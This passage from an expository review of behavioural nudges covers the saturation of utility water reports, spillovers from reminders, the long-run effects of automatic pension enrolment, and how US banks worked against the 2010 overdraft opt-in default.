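An Italian utility began sending a water report to customers, only some of whom were already getting its energy reports. *Widening the scope* (Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the water report over two years with 108,980 customers in Emilia-Romagna. The study is the closest thing to a direct field test of saturation, because it measures the effect of the same nudge on people who receive similar nudges and on people who don't.

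The company sold water, gas and electricity. From October 2019 it e-mailed the water report to randomly selected water customers every two months, soon after the bill. The report compared each household's use with that of other households of the same size and with the most efficient quarter of them. Thrifty customers saw a smiling face and the word "great", while heavy users saw a frowning face and the word "decent". The report also compared the household's use with the previous year's and gave tips for saving water. It had the same layout as the company's electricity and gas reports, and about a third of the customers in the trial already received at least one of those.

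Over the two years, the water report cut water use by 1.4%. The effect did not fade in that time. The saving was 0.6% in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero, and 2.2% in the second. Electricity use also fell, by 0.5%, and gas use did not change detectably. Households could have used less electricity without becoming more concerned about the environment, since running the washing machine less often saves both water and electricity. Bonan and his colleagues note that the fall in electricity use is about the size one would expect from the usual link between the two. The correlation between households' water and electricity use was 0.37, and 0.37 × 1.4% is about 0.5%.

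The averages conceal a large difference between customers who were already getting energy reports and those who weren't:

| Change caused by the water report | No other report | Already getting energy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | −2.4% | 0.0% |
| Electricity use | −1.4% | +0.3% |
| Gas use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the reductions in the middle column differ reliably from zero. The 2.4% water saving is close to the 2.6% found after two years in earlier trials of water messages sent on their own. If the company had tested its water report only on customers who received no other report and then sent it to everyone, it would have expected a saving of 2.4% but got 1.4%. For electricity, Bonan and colleagues give 1.7% in their text, but in their regression table 1.7% is the difference between the two groups.

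The result for water is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimate of zero for customers with energy reports has a standard error of one percentage point, so a true saving of nearly 2% would also fit the data. The difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level. The difference for electricity is much more certain, at more than three times its standard error. This is because smart meters recorded electricity use every month, whereas water readings were irregular and the researchers had to use six-month averages.

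### Did the other reports cause the difference?

The company assigned the water report at random, so it is fair to compare customers with and without it within each column of the table. Comparing the columns with each other isn't fair, because the company didn't assign the energy reports at random and customers in the second column might have ignored the water report for some reason other than the energy reports.

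Bonan and his colleagues dealt with this in three ways. Before the trial, they made sure the randomisation was balanced within each group. They compared each household with its own earlier consumption, which removes permanent differences in water use but not differences in how readily households respond to advice. They also looked into why some customers received energy reports, and found that few had sought them out. Since the start of 2019, the company had included the reports by default in nearly all its offers on the liberalised energy market, without advertising them prominently, so whether customers got them depended mostly on when they had signed up. When the researchers restricted the analysis to customers whose sign-up date was plausibly random, the difference remained.

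That makes it unlikely that the difference comes only from the kind of customer, but it doesn't show how the earlier reports made the water report less effective. Customers who had been reading about their energy use might already have shortened their showers, leaving them less water to save. Or the cause might be congestion, with customers giving each report less attention because they receive more than one.

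Records of visits to the company's website and app suggest congestion. The reports invited customers to log in for more detail, and logins usually rose in a month when an energy report arrived. They rose less among customers who had also started getting the water report, which was assigned at random. The water report therefore took some attention away from the energy reports, which is the kind of harm to other senders that Anderson and de Palma's model of junk mail predicts. However, logins are only a proxy for attention, and customers with energy reports did not use detectably more gas or electricity after the water report arrived.

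If the problem is the effort of attending to several messages, sending them together should help. Of the 10,204 customers who received both the water and the electricity report, the 16% who always got them on the same day saved more electricity than those whose reports arrived on different days. Bonan and his colleagues think this is because two reports take less effort to deal with when they arrive together. They call the finding exploratory, and the caution is warranted because billing dates, rather than random assignment, determined whose reports coincided, and the corresponding estimate for water was too imprecise to be informative.

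The customers do not seem to have resented the extra mail. Over the two years, 21% of gas customers and 23% of electricity customers in the control group cancelled their contracts. The water report lowered these shares by 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points, whether or not the customer was getting other reports. Reactance would have raised cancellations. So if an additional nudge fails to change behaviour, that does not mean it annoys people, and a company that judges its messages by customer loyalty could keep adding reports long after they have stopped saving water.

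### Nudges that worked in a crowd

Other field studies are more encouraging. In the trial that Metcalfe described, two kinds of energy report did not weaken each other. In *What Motivates People to Use Less Water?*, an interview with the Public Policy Institute of California, Jessoe says that the Burbank households were already receiving messages and incentives to save water from both the state and the utility. Even homes that got no report used 26% less water than the year before. The reports still cut use by a further 2.8% to 3.7% in their first six months, while the drought measures were in force.

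The reports worked even in these conditions, which is evidence against a strict limit on how many appeals people can respond to. But the other appeals may still have weakened the reports' effect. Every household in Burbank lived through the same drought campaign, so Jessoe and her colleagues could not compare the effect with what it would have been in a year with fewer appeals. They can only say that it falls within the range that other studies have found.

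Evidence from Burbank does suggest that people read only part of the reports. For 4,701 of the households, the reports also advertised a contest. Anyone who signed up online and met targets for saving water and gas was guaranteed a prize, from a $10 energy-saving kit to an $850 washing machine. Only 68 households signed up, although 253 met the targets, so at least 185 missed a prize for savings they had made anyway. Neither the contest nor changing the tips to emphasise hot water made a difference to water use. Jessoe and colleagues suspect that households overlooked this part of the report, and responded to the comparison with their neighbours or just to receiving the letter.

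West, Fairlie and colleagues studied water reports before and after automated enforcement of local lawn-watering rules began. The reports saved much less water than the enforcement did, but they kept working after it began, and at all hours of the day. Enforcement is not a nudge, though, and because the rules affected only sprinklers, households could still save plenty of water indoors in response to the reports.

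The similarity of the messages may be what sets the Italian case apart. The new report came from the same company, by e-mail, in the same layout as the ones customers already had, but was about a different resource. In Burbank, the report was a new kind of message supporting a campaign people already knew about. This explanation is a guess from very few cases, which also differ in country, climate and the precision of their measurements. A trial could test it by giving half the recipients the added report in a different design.

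### Reminders and the tasks nobody mentions

The weakness of the Italian study is that the reports customers already received were not randomly assigned. Koch, Mønster and Nafziger (2024), in *Spillover effects of reminder nudges in complex environments*, avoided that problem by using a computer game in which they controlled how many actions people were reminded about. Their 1,542 participants had to keep track of several actions and carry them out within a short time, and some received reminders about one or more of them.

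Reminders increased the total number of actions people performed, because they increased the reminded actions more than they reduced the others. Reminding people about more actions raised the total further, but with diminishing returns, and people performed the actions that still had no reminder even less often. This harm was not inevitable, since a reminder could have freed attention for other actions by giving people one less thing to remember, but in this game the loss outweighed any such benefit.

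In a second stage, the reminders stopped. The gain on the actions people had been reminded about shrank, while people kept neglecting the other actions. *Nudging in Complex Environments* (2023), the earlier version of the paper, reports that the positive effect "partially fades out so that, overall, reminders have no effect".

To illustrate how these results fit together with invented numbers, suppose a player has six tasks and does each half the time, or an average of three per round.

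| | Each reminded task | Each other task | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | – | 50% | 3.0 |
| Reminders for two tasks | 80% | 45% | 3.4 |
| Reminders for four tasks | 75% | 35% | 3.7 |
| After withdrawing the two reminders | 60% | 45% | 3.0 |

The first two reminders add 0.4 tasks per round, and the next two add only 0.3. Someone who sent the first two and measured only the tasks they were for would report a gain of 0.6 and miss the 0.2 lost elsewhere. In the last row, players still do the tasks that used to have reminders more often than they did at the start. Someone who followed up on only those tasks would conclude that the reminders had formed a good habit, and would miss that players do no more tasks in total than before any reminders were sent.

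Koch and colleagues' experiment supported both common answers about saturation. More reminders got more done in total, but each additional one added less. Outside the laboratory, Trachtman had also found that messages about meditation or meal tracking harmed the activity they did not mention, but had not found diminishing returns. The new and more troubling finding is that the neglect continued after the reminders stopped. Players may have learned to rely on the game to tell them what needed attention and kept waiting for it to do so, although the experiment did not establish the reason.

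A game that lasts minutes exaggerates some of the pressure of ordinary life, because a player who looks away from one task may lose the chance to do it, while a household can read its water report on Sunday and its electricity report on Monday. A single designer also chose all the game's reminders. When many senders act independently, no one can see which tasks have been left out, and nobody is likely to withdraw all the reminders at once.

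Evidence on what happens when a nudge ends is otherwise thin. *The Effects of Nudges*, a chapter of van Rookhuijzen's thesis that was also published separately, found only four earlier studies that had measured the same people again after the nudge was removed. Where the nudge had worked, its effect did not carry over to the next choice, and in one experiment people compensated by moving in the opposite direction. In all of these studies the second choice differed in some way from the first, which makes carrying over less likely. The home energy reports remain the main exception, and people received them repeatedly for about two years, which gave them time to change what they did unprompted.

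## Automatic pension enrolment: a default that became standard

Unlike an energy report, which somebody has to open, automatic pension enrolment can work without employees noticing it. In the usual American workplace savings plan, the 401(k), new staff traditionally had to sign up and choose how much of their pay to save and how to invest it. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a set share of pay, usually 3% to 6%, and puts it in a standard investment. Employees who do nothing keep saving at that rate, but they can change it or leave the plan.

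The best-known evidence comes from a large American company that switched to automatic enrolment. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared staff hired before and after the switch. Among those with three to fifteen months' service, 37% of the earlier group were in the plan, compared with 86% of the later group. Nearly two thirds of the automatically enrolled staff had kept both the default savings rate and the default investment.

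### Why people stay where the default puts them

Most people who don't save for retirement are not against it. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) of their own research, describes a 2001 survey of one large employer's staff. In it, 68% said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% went on to do so. Procrastination keeps people out of a plan if they have to fill in a form to join, but it keeps them in if they are enrolled automatically and have to fill in a form to leave.

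The same researchers studied a company that had required every new employee to state a savings rate by a deadline, then dropped the requirement and let people sign up whenever they liked. Three months after being hired, employees who had faced the deadline had a participation rate 28 percentage points higher than those who had not. Employees without a deadline took two and a half years to reach the same participation rate. Many of those outside the plan evidently wanted to join but had not got round to it.

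The effort of enrolling also matters. When two large employers gave staff who had not been saving a simplified form with a single box to tick, 10% to 20% of them joined within three months. Employer contributions seem to matter less than one might expect. When a company with automatic enrolment stopped contributing to its employees' savings, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

Staff may also take the default as advice, assuming the employer has chosen a sensible rate. Madrian and Shea thought this contributed to their result alongside inertia, but the two are hard to separate. One employer raised its default from 3% of pay to 6%. Among staff with 15 to 24 months' service, the share saving exactly 3% was 28% under the old default and 4% under the new one, while the share saving 6% rose from 24% to 49%. Staff would behave this way whether they trusted the employer's judgement or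 never looked at the rate.

The effects of procrastination and effort should not weaken as more employers adopt the same default, because employees who never fill in the opt-out form stay enrolled whatever other employers do. The effect of the default as implied advice is less predictable, since it could weaken once people see enrolment as a legal formality or strengthen if they conclude that everyone saves.

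### From one company to whole countries

The early studies influenced American law. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to use automatic enrolment and automatic escalation, which raises an employee's savings rate every year, typically by 1% of pay, unless the employee declines. By 2019, 40% of private-sector workers with a 401(k) or similar plan were in one with automatic enrolment. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new plans to include both features. Ten states have passed laws requiring employers without a plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts.

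Britain began requiring employers to enrol staff in workplace pensions in 2012. The duty now covers staff who are between 22 and the state pension age and earn more than £10,000 a year. The minimum contribution is 8% of qualifying earnings, made up of 4% from the employee, 3% from the employer and 1% in tax relief (Department for Work and Pensions, *Workplace pension participation and savings trends statistics*). Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and Turkey also have national schemes, and Ireland started one in January 2026.

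### Do more people opt out when everyone is enrolled?

If people tire of a default that every employer uses, more of them should opt out as it spreads. Until recently, Britain's official statistics showed no sign of this. DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025) put opt-outs at about 8% to 10% of new savers. Fewer than 1% of existing savers stopped saving in any quarter, a rate that had been stable for years.

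The latest figures on people leaving their pensions are slightly worse. In July 2026, DWP's *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026) reported that opting out and stopping contributions had both risen in the latest year, though they remained low relative to the eligible workforce. About 11% to 12% of new savers now opt out, according to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*. Participation still rose, from 89% of eligible employees in 2024 to 90% in 2025, or 22.6 million people. That is only partly reassuring, because new savers are a small part of the total and a change in their behaviour could take years to show up in overall participation.

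Fatigue is one possible reason for the rise, but there are at least two others. The DWP has suggested that the cost of living affects opt-outs, since pension contributions reduce take-home pay. The type of person enrolled has also changed. Corporate Adviser, a trade magazine, points out that the £10,000 threshold has stayed the same while wages have risen, so employers now have to enrol more young and low-paid workers. The headline rate combines people enrolled for the first time with people whom several employers have already enrolled. To identify fatigue, researchers would have to compare people of similar age and pay from each group.

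Britain raised the minimum pension contribution from 2% of earnings to 5% in 2018 and to 8% in 2019, and opt-outs did not increase significantly. But opting out also became more expensive, because an employee who left gave up an employer contribution of 3% rather than 1%. The increases therefore don't show how people would respond to a larger deduction alone.

Ireland's scheme began when automatic enrolment was already familiar in other countries. It covers employees aged 23 to 60 who earn at least €20,000 and have no adequate pension. Those enrolled could first leave on 1 July 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *First auto-enrolment opt-out window opens*, 2026). Over the next two months, just over 29,000 did so, less than 4% of the 800,000 enrolled, according to an Irish Times report of 3 September 2026. The minister responsible called this well below global levels (The Irish Times, *Almost 30,000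 people opt out of State's auto-enrolment pension scheme*, 2026). The comparison makes Ireland's rate look somewhat lower than it should, because that rate is a share of everyone enrolled, possibly including people who joined too recently to leave, whereas Britain's is a share of new savers. After two years, Ireland will re-enrol those who left, which will show whether people who have refused a default once accept it the second time.

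None of these countries is a test of congestion, because even where every employer uses automatic enrolment, most workers encounter one pension default at a time, when they start a job. Universal adoption makes the technique more familiar but does not increase the number of decisions a person faces on a given day.

Employers' defaults can still affect one another. Choukhmane found that workers who had been automatically enrolled by one employer were less likely to save at their next job if they had to sign up themselves. This drop did not occur when the next employer also enrolled them automatically. A default may therefore do more good when other employers use it too, which is the opposite of what happens when senders compete for attention.

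### From participation to savings

A high participation rate doesn't guarantee that people retire with much more money. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to establish the early results, tried to measure how much more people accumulate. They used the records of nine American firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011 for new staff only. At each firm, they compared people hired in the year before the change (55,937 across all nine firms) with people hired in the year after (62,430). Four firms introduced automatic enrolment, two added automatic escalation to existing enrolment, and three introduced both.

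To compare people who stayed for different lengths of time, they converted each person's savings into a single rate: the constant share of pay that would have produced the same final balance. Suppose an employee contributes 4% of pay, the employer adds 2%, and the employee leaves after two years. Ignoring investment returns, the account has received 12% of a year's pay. If the employee leaves too early to keep the employer's share, 8% remains. If the employee then withdraws 42% of that, about 4.6% remains, which is the same as saving

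4.6% / 2 = 2.3% of pay a year.

Anyone who looked only at contributions would have recorded 6%. The study's own calculation is similar but assumes that investments return 5% a year.

By this measure, automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6% of pay, escalation added to existing enrolment raised it by 0.2%, and both together raised it by 0.8%. A projection from the first year, with the high acceptance of escalation that earlier research reported, would have given an average of 2.6% across the nine firms. The full calculation gives 0.6%, a reduction of 77%. Beshears and colleagues show where the effect went at the four firms that introduced enrolment alone:

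| What the estimate takes into account | Increase in saving, percentage points of pay |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Behaviour over five years | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions that leavers lose | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals when people leave | 0.6 |

The sample of nine firms is small, and the staff hired before and after the change differed. The estimate for escalation is especially uncertain because it comes from only two firms. It was 0.7% before the researchers adjusted for differences such as pay, and at one of the two firms the new staff earned noticeably more than those hired before the change.

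Choi and colleagues also assume that people who change jobs move to a firm with the same kind of plan and behave there exactly as they did before. This lets them estimate the effect of a policy that every employer adopts, but it rules out the possibility that people respond differently to their fourth automatic enrolment than to their first. The British opt-out figures are more useful for that question, despite their ambiguities.

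### Where the savings go

The first reduction in the table occurs because employees who are not enrolled automatically gradually sign up themselves. The same happened in earlier studies of other large employers, where automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by only 31 to 34 after three years. Employees also changed their contribution rates more than economists had expected. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half the staff who were still there after five years had changed their rate at least twice since their fourth month.

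A default can also reduce saving among people who would otherwise have saved more. Of the four firms, the one with the highest enrolment default, 5% of pay, had the smallest first-year effect, before adjustment for differences between the two groups. Its new staff had already been saving a good deal, and the default seems to have led some of them to accept a lower rate.

Job changes matter more. Between 43% and 90% of new staff left within five years, depending on the firm. At one firm, about a fifth had gone before automatic enrolment took effect in the fourth month. Job changes also weaken escalation, because someone who moves to another firm that uses it starts again at the lowest contribution rate.

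Employees who leave early may also lose their employer's contributions. Many plans let employees keep this money only after a minimum period of service, a condition known as vesting. Four of the nine firms let employees keep none of it if they left within three years, two released it in stages, and three let employees keep all of it from the start. Lost employer contributions account for 0.3 points of the fall in the table.

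The largest loss comes from withdrawals. On average, employees who left took 42% of their balances in cash instead of keeping it in a retirement account. Another default is partly responsible. During the study period, an employer could close a former employee's account of less than $1,000 and send the money by cheque, unless the employee gave instructions to move it elsewhere. Almost all the money in these accounts left the retirement system, compared with about half in accounts just above $1,000, which employers could not close this way.

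Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so this rule particularly affects the people enrolled this way. They withdrew about 9 percentage points more of their balances than staff hired before the change, but the two groups differed little when their balances were similar. An employee who does nothing can therefore start saving under one default and lose those savings under another.

### Refusing the yearly increase

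Automatic escalation looks most like a nudge that wears out, because fewer people accept the increase each year. At the five firms in the main study that used it, only 40% of staff still employed on the first escalation date accepted the increase. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% would accept escalation when it was the default, but it mostly measured whether people had opted out before the first increase was due, not whether their contribution rate went up.

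But the pattern does not fit habituation well. Most refusals came at the first date, before anyone could get used to the increases. After that, acceptance fell by about a sixth and then by about a fifth. Some decline would occur even if nobody's attitude changed, because people who leave escalation usually stay out, and people who reach the plan's maximum rate no longer count as accepting. Each increase also takes another 1% of pay, so somebody who accepts two and refuses a third may be unable to afford more.

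Vanguard, a large investment company that runs many such plans, recorded acceptance rates of 63%, 63% and 60% after one, two and three years, almost no decline. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have found the escalation dates more noticeable. If so, the default was much less effective when people noticed it. When the researchers applied Vanguard's acceptance rates to their firms, the estimated effect of escalation alone rose to 0.9% of pay, and that of both policies together rose to 1.1%. Even these figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that none of the extra people accepting would have raised their savings anyway. In the actual data, staff without escalation raised their contributions almost as quickly as staff with it.

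Reactance has even less support. If it were driving behaviour, automatically enrolled staff would have saved less than those who had to sign up, but on average they saved more. At one firm the full estimate, before adjustment for differences between the groups, was slightly below zero, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. That firm's 5% default seems to have held back keen savers, which suggests people followed the default rather than resisted it. Some individuals may well opt out because they resent the deduction, but payroll records don't show their reasons.

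The other losses are not signs of habituation or reactance either. People who leave early lose money under vesting rules whatever they think of the default. The catching up happens among people who were not nudged, and people withdraw savings because they need cash or because the plan sends it to them.

### Smaller, but still worth having

Critics of nudging seized on the result. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a reader who wrote in an e-mail subject line that the "crown jewel of the Nudge literature" had its effect cut by 76%. The "Edlin factor" is the blog's name for the amount by which a reader should shrink a published estimate. The original finding survives, although that framing suggests the kind of exaggeration that publication bias produces. Automatic enrolment did raise participation dramatically at the companies studied, but its projected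 effect on savings over a working life, based on early participation and contributions, shrank.

Choi and colleagues still think automatic policies are probably cost-effective, because they cost little to run. The 0.6-point gain from enrolment is also larger than it sounds, because it is 19% of what comparable staff were saving without it. The gain is 22% for both policies together and only 4% for escalation alone. To raise retirement savings much more, the researchers suggest making the money harder to withdraw before retirement or making more saving compulsory. Beshears and colleagues add that withdrawing early is not always a mistake, because someone between jobs may need the money more now than in old age.

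The estimates also leave out borrowing. If people made up for lower take-home pay by borrowing, their pension balances would overstate how much they had saved. The first careful test found little sign of this. When the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees at 3% of pay, the policy raised their total contributions after four years by 4.1% of a year's pay, with no statistically significant change in credit scores or most kinds of debt.

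A later, larger British study found that automatic enrolment increased borrowing. The government had randomly assigned the dates on which employers with fewer than 30 staff had to start enrolling them, so researchers could compare workers whose employers started earlier and later. Each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to pension contributions and £7 to unsecured debt, such as credit card balances. Borrowing therefore offset 18% to 22% of the new pension saving. The American study had too few people to rule out an offset of that size.

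The extra debt does not seem to have caused financial difficulty. Loan defaults fell, average credit scores rose slightly, and the chance of having a mortgage rose by 0.6 percentage points a year. The British figure may not apply directly to the United States, where people can more easily withdraw pension savings when they change jobs. Some Americans may make withdrawals when a British worker would borrow, so subtracting a fifth from Choi and colleagues' 0.6 points could count part of the loss twice.

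## The overdraft opt-in rule: when firms work against a default

Employers who enrol their staff in a pension usually want them to stay enrolled. American banks had the opposite incentive in 2010, when regulators introduced a default that put about $20 billion a year in fees at risk.

An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. Until 2010, most American banks did this automatically and charged a fee. At banks studied by a federal agency in 2006, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repays after a week, that is a loan at an annual interest rate of

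27/20 × 365/7 ≈ 70, or about 7,000%.

Under the new rule, banks may not charge an overdraft fee on cash machine withdrawals or ordinary debit card purchases unless the customer has agreed to the fees in advance (opted in). If the customer does nothing, the bank normally declines the transaction at no charge. The rule took effect on 1 July 2010 for new accounts and on 15 August for existing ones, according to *Checking Account Overdraft* (2014), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The rule does not cover cheques or recurring payments such as rent, which customers had said they wanted banks to pay.

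The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rule, took the idea from pensions and cited Madrian and Shea's study as evidence that people stick with defaults. To prevent evasion, it required banks to get customers' active consent after giving them a notice separate from the small print, and to offer the same account terms to those who refused.

### How banks moved customers out of the default

Willis's *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law review article behind the Credit Slips post, describes how banks responded to the opt-in rule by finding ways to remove or reverse the procrastination, effort and implied advice that keep people in pension defaults.

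Banks began urging their customers to opt in before the rule took effect, when they could still present the new default as a loss of existing overdraft coverage. "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection", one bank urged. A bank employee explained that because "people are scared of change", nearly everyone agreed to opt in when told that it would keep their account as it was.

Banks then made it harder for customers to stay in the default by putting off a choice. New customers had to tick yes or no before they could open an account, a requirement the regulators allowed. Some existing customers could not reach their online accounts until they had clicked one or the other.

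For other customers, staying in the default became more trouble than leaving it. They could opt in by returning a postage-paid card, pressing a button on a cash machine or saying yes to a member of staff. If they refused, banks kept writing, e-mailing and calling. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

The explanations were often confusing. Banks sold the coverage under names such as "Courtesy Pay" and "Account Protector", and some letters implied that the account would stop working properly if the customer didn't reply. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, surveyed people who had opted in, according to The Financial Brand, a banking trade site. In the survey, 60% said an important reason for opting in was to avoid a fee when the bank declined their debit card, although no such fee existed. Avoiding bounced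 cheques was an important reason for 64%, although the rule did not affect cheques.

A default of no coverage can imply advice against having it, and banks also gave customers the opposite advice. Some told customers that most people preferred to have the coverage. According to one bank's form, opting in took effect immediately but refusing could take two business days, as if coverage were the default and the bank had to remove it.

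Banks focused on the customers who paid the most fees, telephoning them or approaching them in branches, and at least one institution paid staff a bonus for signing them up. Sarin's *Making Consumer Finance Work* (2019) describes an extreme case at TCF, a Minnesota bank that required branch staff to sign up at least 80% of new accounts. Staff asked reluctant customers to imagine their car breaking down in the cold, with $50 in the account and an $80 bill for roadside help.

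Most of these tactics complied with the letter of the rule, although Willis argues that some banks broke it by giving customers who opted in extra time to cover a purchase. Much of Willis's evidence comes from news reports, customers' complaints and surveys by campaign groups, so it doesn't show how many banks used these tactics. Moebs, an industry consultancy cited by The Financial Brand, found that 56% of banks and credit unions did not change their overdraft programmes in response to the rule.

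### How many customers opted in

Estimates of the opt-in rate range from about one customer in six to three in four. The lowest comes from the CFPB (2013), which studied a small number of large banks. Sarin and Willis both report its figures, and The Financial Brand collected most of the others:

| Who made the estimate | Whom it covers | Share who opted in |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | All accounts at the large banks studied | 16% |
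| CFPB | New accounts at those banks | 22% |
| Center for Responsible Lending | Account holders | 33% |
| American Bankers Association | Consumers | 46% |
| Community banks, reported by the CFPB | All accounts at banks offering coverage | 60% |
| Moebs | Account holders | 60% to 80% |

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between banks. In 2011, more than 40% of new customers opted in at some banks and fewer than 10% at others, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Releases Alarming Overdraft Fees Report*. Community banks depended more on overdraft fees than large banks did and seem to have promoted overdraft coverage harder, so an estimate based on large banks will be lower than one that includes many small ones.

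Regulators mainly wanted to protect people who overdrew repeatedly, so who opted in matters more than the average opt-in rate. The CFPB's *Frequent Overdrafters* (2017) found that customers with more than ten overdrafts or rejected payments a year held 9% of accounts and paid 79% of the fees. By the end of 2010, 45% of the heaviest users at the large banks had opted in, and 66% at the banks with the highest rates. JPMorgan Chase reported 53% for its frequent overdrafters, while Moebs thought almost all such customers had opted in.

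A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Before the rule, about 9% of customers paid 84% of overdraft and rejected-payment fees. If the 45% who opted in were typical of that group, they had been paying

0.45 × 84% ≈ 38% of all fees.

The 16% of accounts that had opted in produced more than a third of banks' fees, and banks could keep charging them. That share is approximate because the total includes fees on cheques, which banks could charge whether or not a customer opted in.

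CU Times' *These People Pay the Most Overdraft Fees* (2017) reports that frequent overdrafters who had opted in typically paid 18 fees a year, or $612, while customers who behaved similarly but had not opted in typically paid five, or $170. The CFPB found that heavy overdraft users who declined to opt in saved an average of more than $450 in the second half of 2010.

Neither comparison was randomised. People who expect to overdraw have more reason to opt in, and people selected because they had an unusually bad six months would probably have overdrawn less in the next six anyway. But the differences are large, and the rule is an obvious explanation, since banks could not charge people who had not opted in for debit card overdrafts.

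### The case that the rule worked

Sarin rejects Willis's view that the rule largely failed. The share of customers whom banks could charge for these overdrafts fell from 100% to 16%. Banks' income from service charges on deposit accounts, which includes overdraft fees, fell by 14% over the following year and did not recover. Banks had warned that customers would pay in other ways, and free current accounts did become rarer. But this happened mainly at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which had also lost income to a separate law capping what they could charge shops for debit card payments. Sarin therefore attributes most of the decline in free accounts to that law.

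Among the largest banks, Bank of America stopped charging overdraft fees on debit card purchases, Citigroup did not charge them, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase dropped them for small purchases. Together the four held more than 40% of American deposits. Sarin considers TCF the exception, with an opt-in rate more than three times the industry average.

Willis and Sarin cite similar falls in revenue but judge them against different benchmarks. Willis cites an estimate that overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, close to Sarin's figure for service charges, and considers the rule a failure because automatic pension enrolment had a much larger effect. Sarin considers it a success because charges still fell after banks had said they would recover the loss. Debit card overdraft fees probably fell by more than either figure, since both totals include fees the rule did not restrict. But the rule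 applied to every bank at once, soon after a deep recession, so there is no control group to show how much of the fall it caused.

The drop from 100% to 16% makes the rule look more effective than it was, because about three quarters of customers had not been overdrawing. Willis's claim that the rule "dramatically failed" frequent overdrafters is also too strong. At the large banks, 55% of the heaviest users had not opted in by the end of 2010, despite the marketing. The default held for many of the people it was meant to protect, though for a much smaller share than the 84% of all customers in Sarin's figure.

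Sarin acknowledges that frequent overdrafters may have opted in at a high rate either because banks targeted them or because they wanted the coverage, since borrowing elsewhere would cost as much or more. In a 2012 survey, over half of people who had overdrawn more than ten times in a year said they would rather have the purchase declined. But a large minority may have preferred to pay the fee, so an opt-in rate of 45% does not by itself prove that people chose against their own wishes. It also doesn't show whether they understood the choice.

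### Opting in without the information to choose

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that a complicated choice can lead people to leave a default, although it is often assumed to make them stay because they don't understand the alternatives. They separate the effort of leaving, such as filling in a form, from the effort of finding out whether leaving is a good idea. When finding out takes too much effort, people can still tick a box without doing it. They call the result uninformed opt-out, which in the overdraft case means opting in to the fees without knowing enough to judge them.

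Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose overdraft coverage is worth $5 a year to the 90% of customers who rarely need it, and costs the other 10% a net $300 a year because they overdraw often. A customer who knows these odds, but not which group they belong to, expects to lose on average:

0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $300 = −$25.50.

That customer should stay in the default. Now suppose that "protection" sounds reassuring and the customer puts the risk of overdrawing often at only 1%. The expected result becomes a small gain:

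0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $300 = $1.95.

The customer will opt in if doing so takes less than $1.95 worth of effort. Checking old statements first seems worth only $3, because it would avoid what looks like a 1% chance of losing $300. If checking takes an hour, most people won't bother. Requiring another signature makes opting in slightly more work but doesn't correct the customer's mistaken 1% estimate.

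Surveys support this account. Willis cites a 2012 survey in which over half of the people who had paid a debit card or cash machine overdraft fee did not believe they had opted in. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (2017) found that nearly 70% of people who had paid a debit card overdraft fee in the past year did not know they could have overdrafts declined at no cost.

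Timely information also changes behaviour. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite British studies in which automatic text alerts reduced overdraft charges by 21% to 25%. Many customers evidently preferred to avoid the fee once they knew it was coming. But most charges remained, so alerts came too late, went unread or reached people who needed the money.

The same problem can weaken a default that no firm opposes. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar note that about 60% of employees switched away from a default pension contribution rate of 3% of pay, many with only a vague sense that the rate was wrong for them.

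### Four conditions that make a default fail

Willis draws a general lesson from the overdraft case: a protective default is unlikely to hold when

1. a firm has a strong enough motive to oppose it,
2. that firm can reach people while they are able to leave the default,
3. people find the decision confusing, and
4. people are unsure what they want.

Automatic pension enrolment meets the last three conditions but not the first, because employers and pension providers generally gain when staff stay in.

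Credit cards are a better test of the firm's motive because the default was almost the same. A law passed in 2009 required card companies to get a customer's consent before charging a fee for going over the credit limit. It also limited the fee, in practice to about $35 a month. Most companies made little effort to persuade customers to consent because they decided the remaining income was not worth the cost. The comparison suggests that the money at stake matters more than the wording of the consent form, although credit cards and overdrafts differ in other ways.

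A firm can draw people away from a default even when it doesn't control the form they use to choose. When Sweden introduced individual pension investments, the government ran the scheme and put anyone who made no choice into a low-fee default fund. Private funds advertised heavily to attract people away from it, and the most expensive funds were very successful. The government had also encouraged people to choose for themselves, so advertising doesn't fully explain that success.

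The third and fourth conditions are unusual because they can strengthen a default as well as weaken it. Confused or undecided people tend to stay with the default if nobody interferes, but they are also easier for a firm to persuade. People who already know what they want are hard to sway, whether by a default or by a firm. In one American experiment, putting part of a tax refund into savings by default made no difference to low-income households, probably because they had already planned how to spend it.

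Willis derived the conditions largely from cases whose results were already known, so their fit with those cases is weak evidence. A stricter test is whether they predict later cases. Willis expected privacy defaults on the internet to fail under these conditions, since websites profit from tracking and control the screen on which visitors consent to it.

### The same customer in different surroundings

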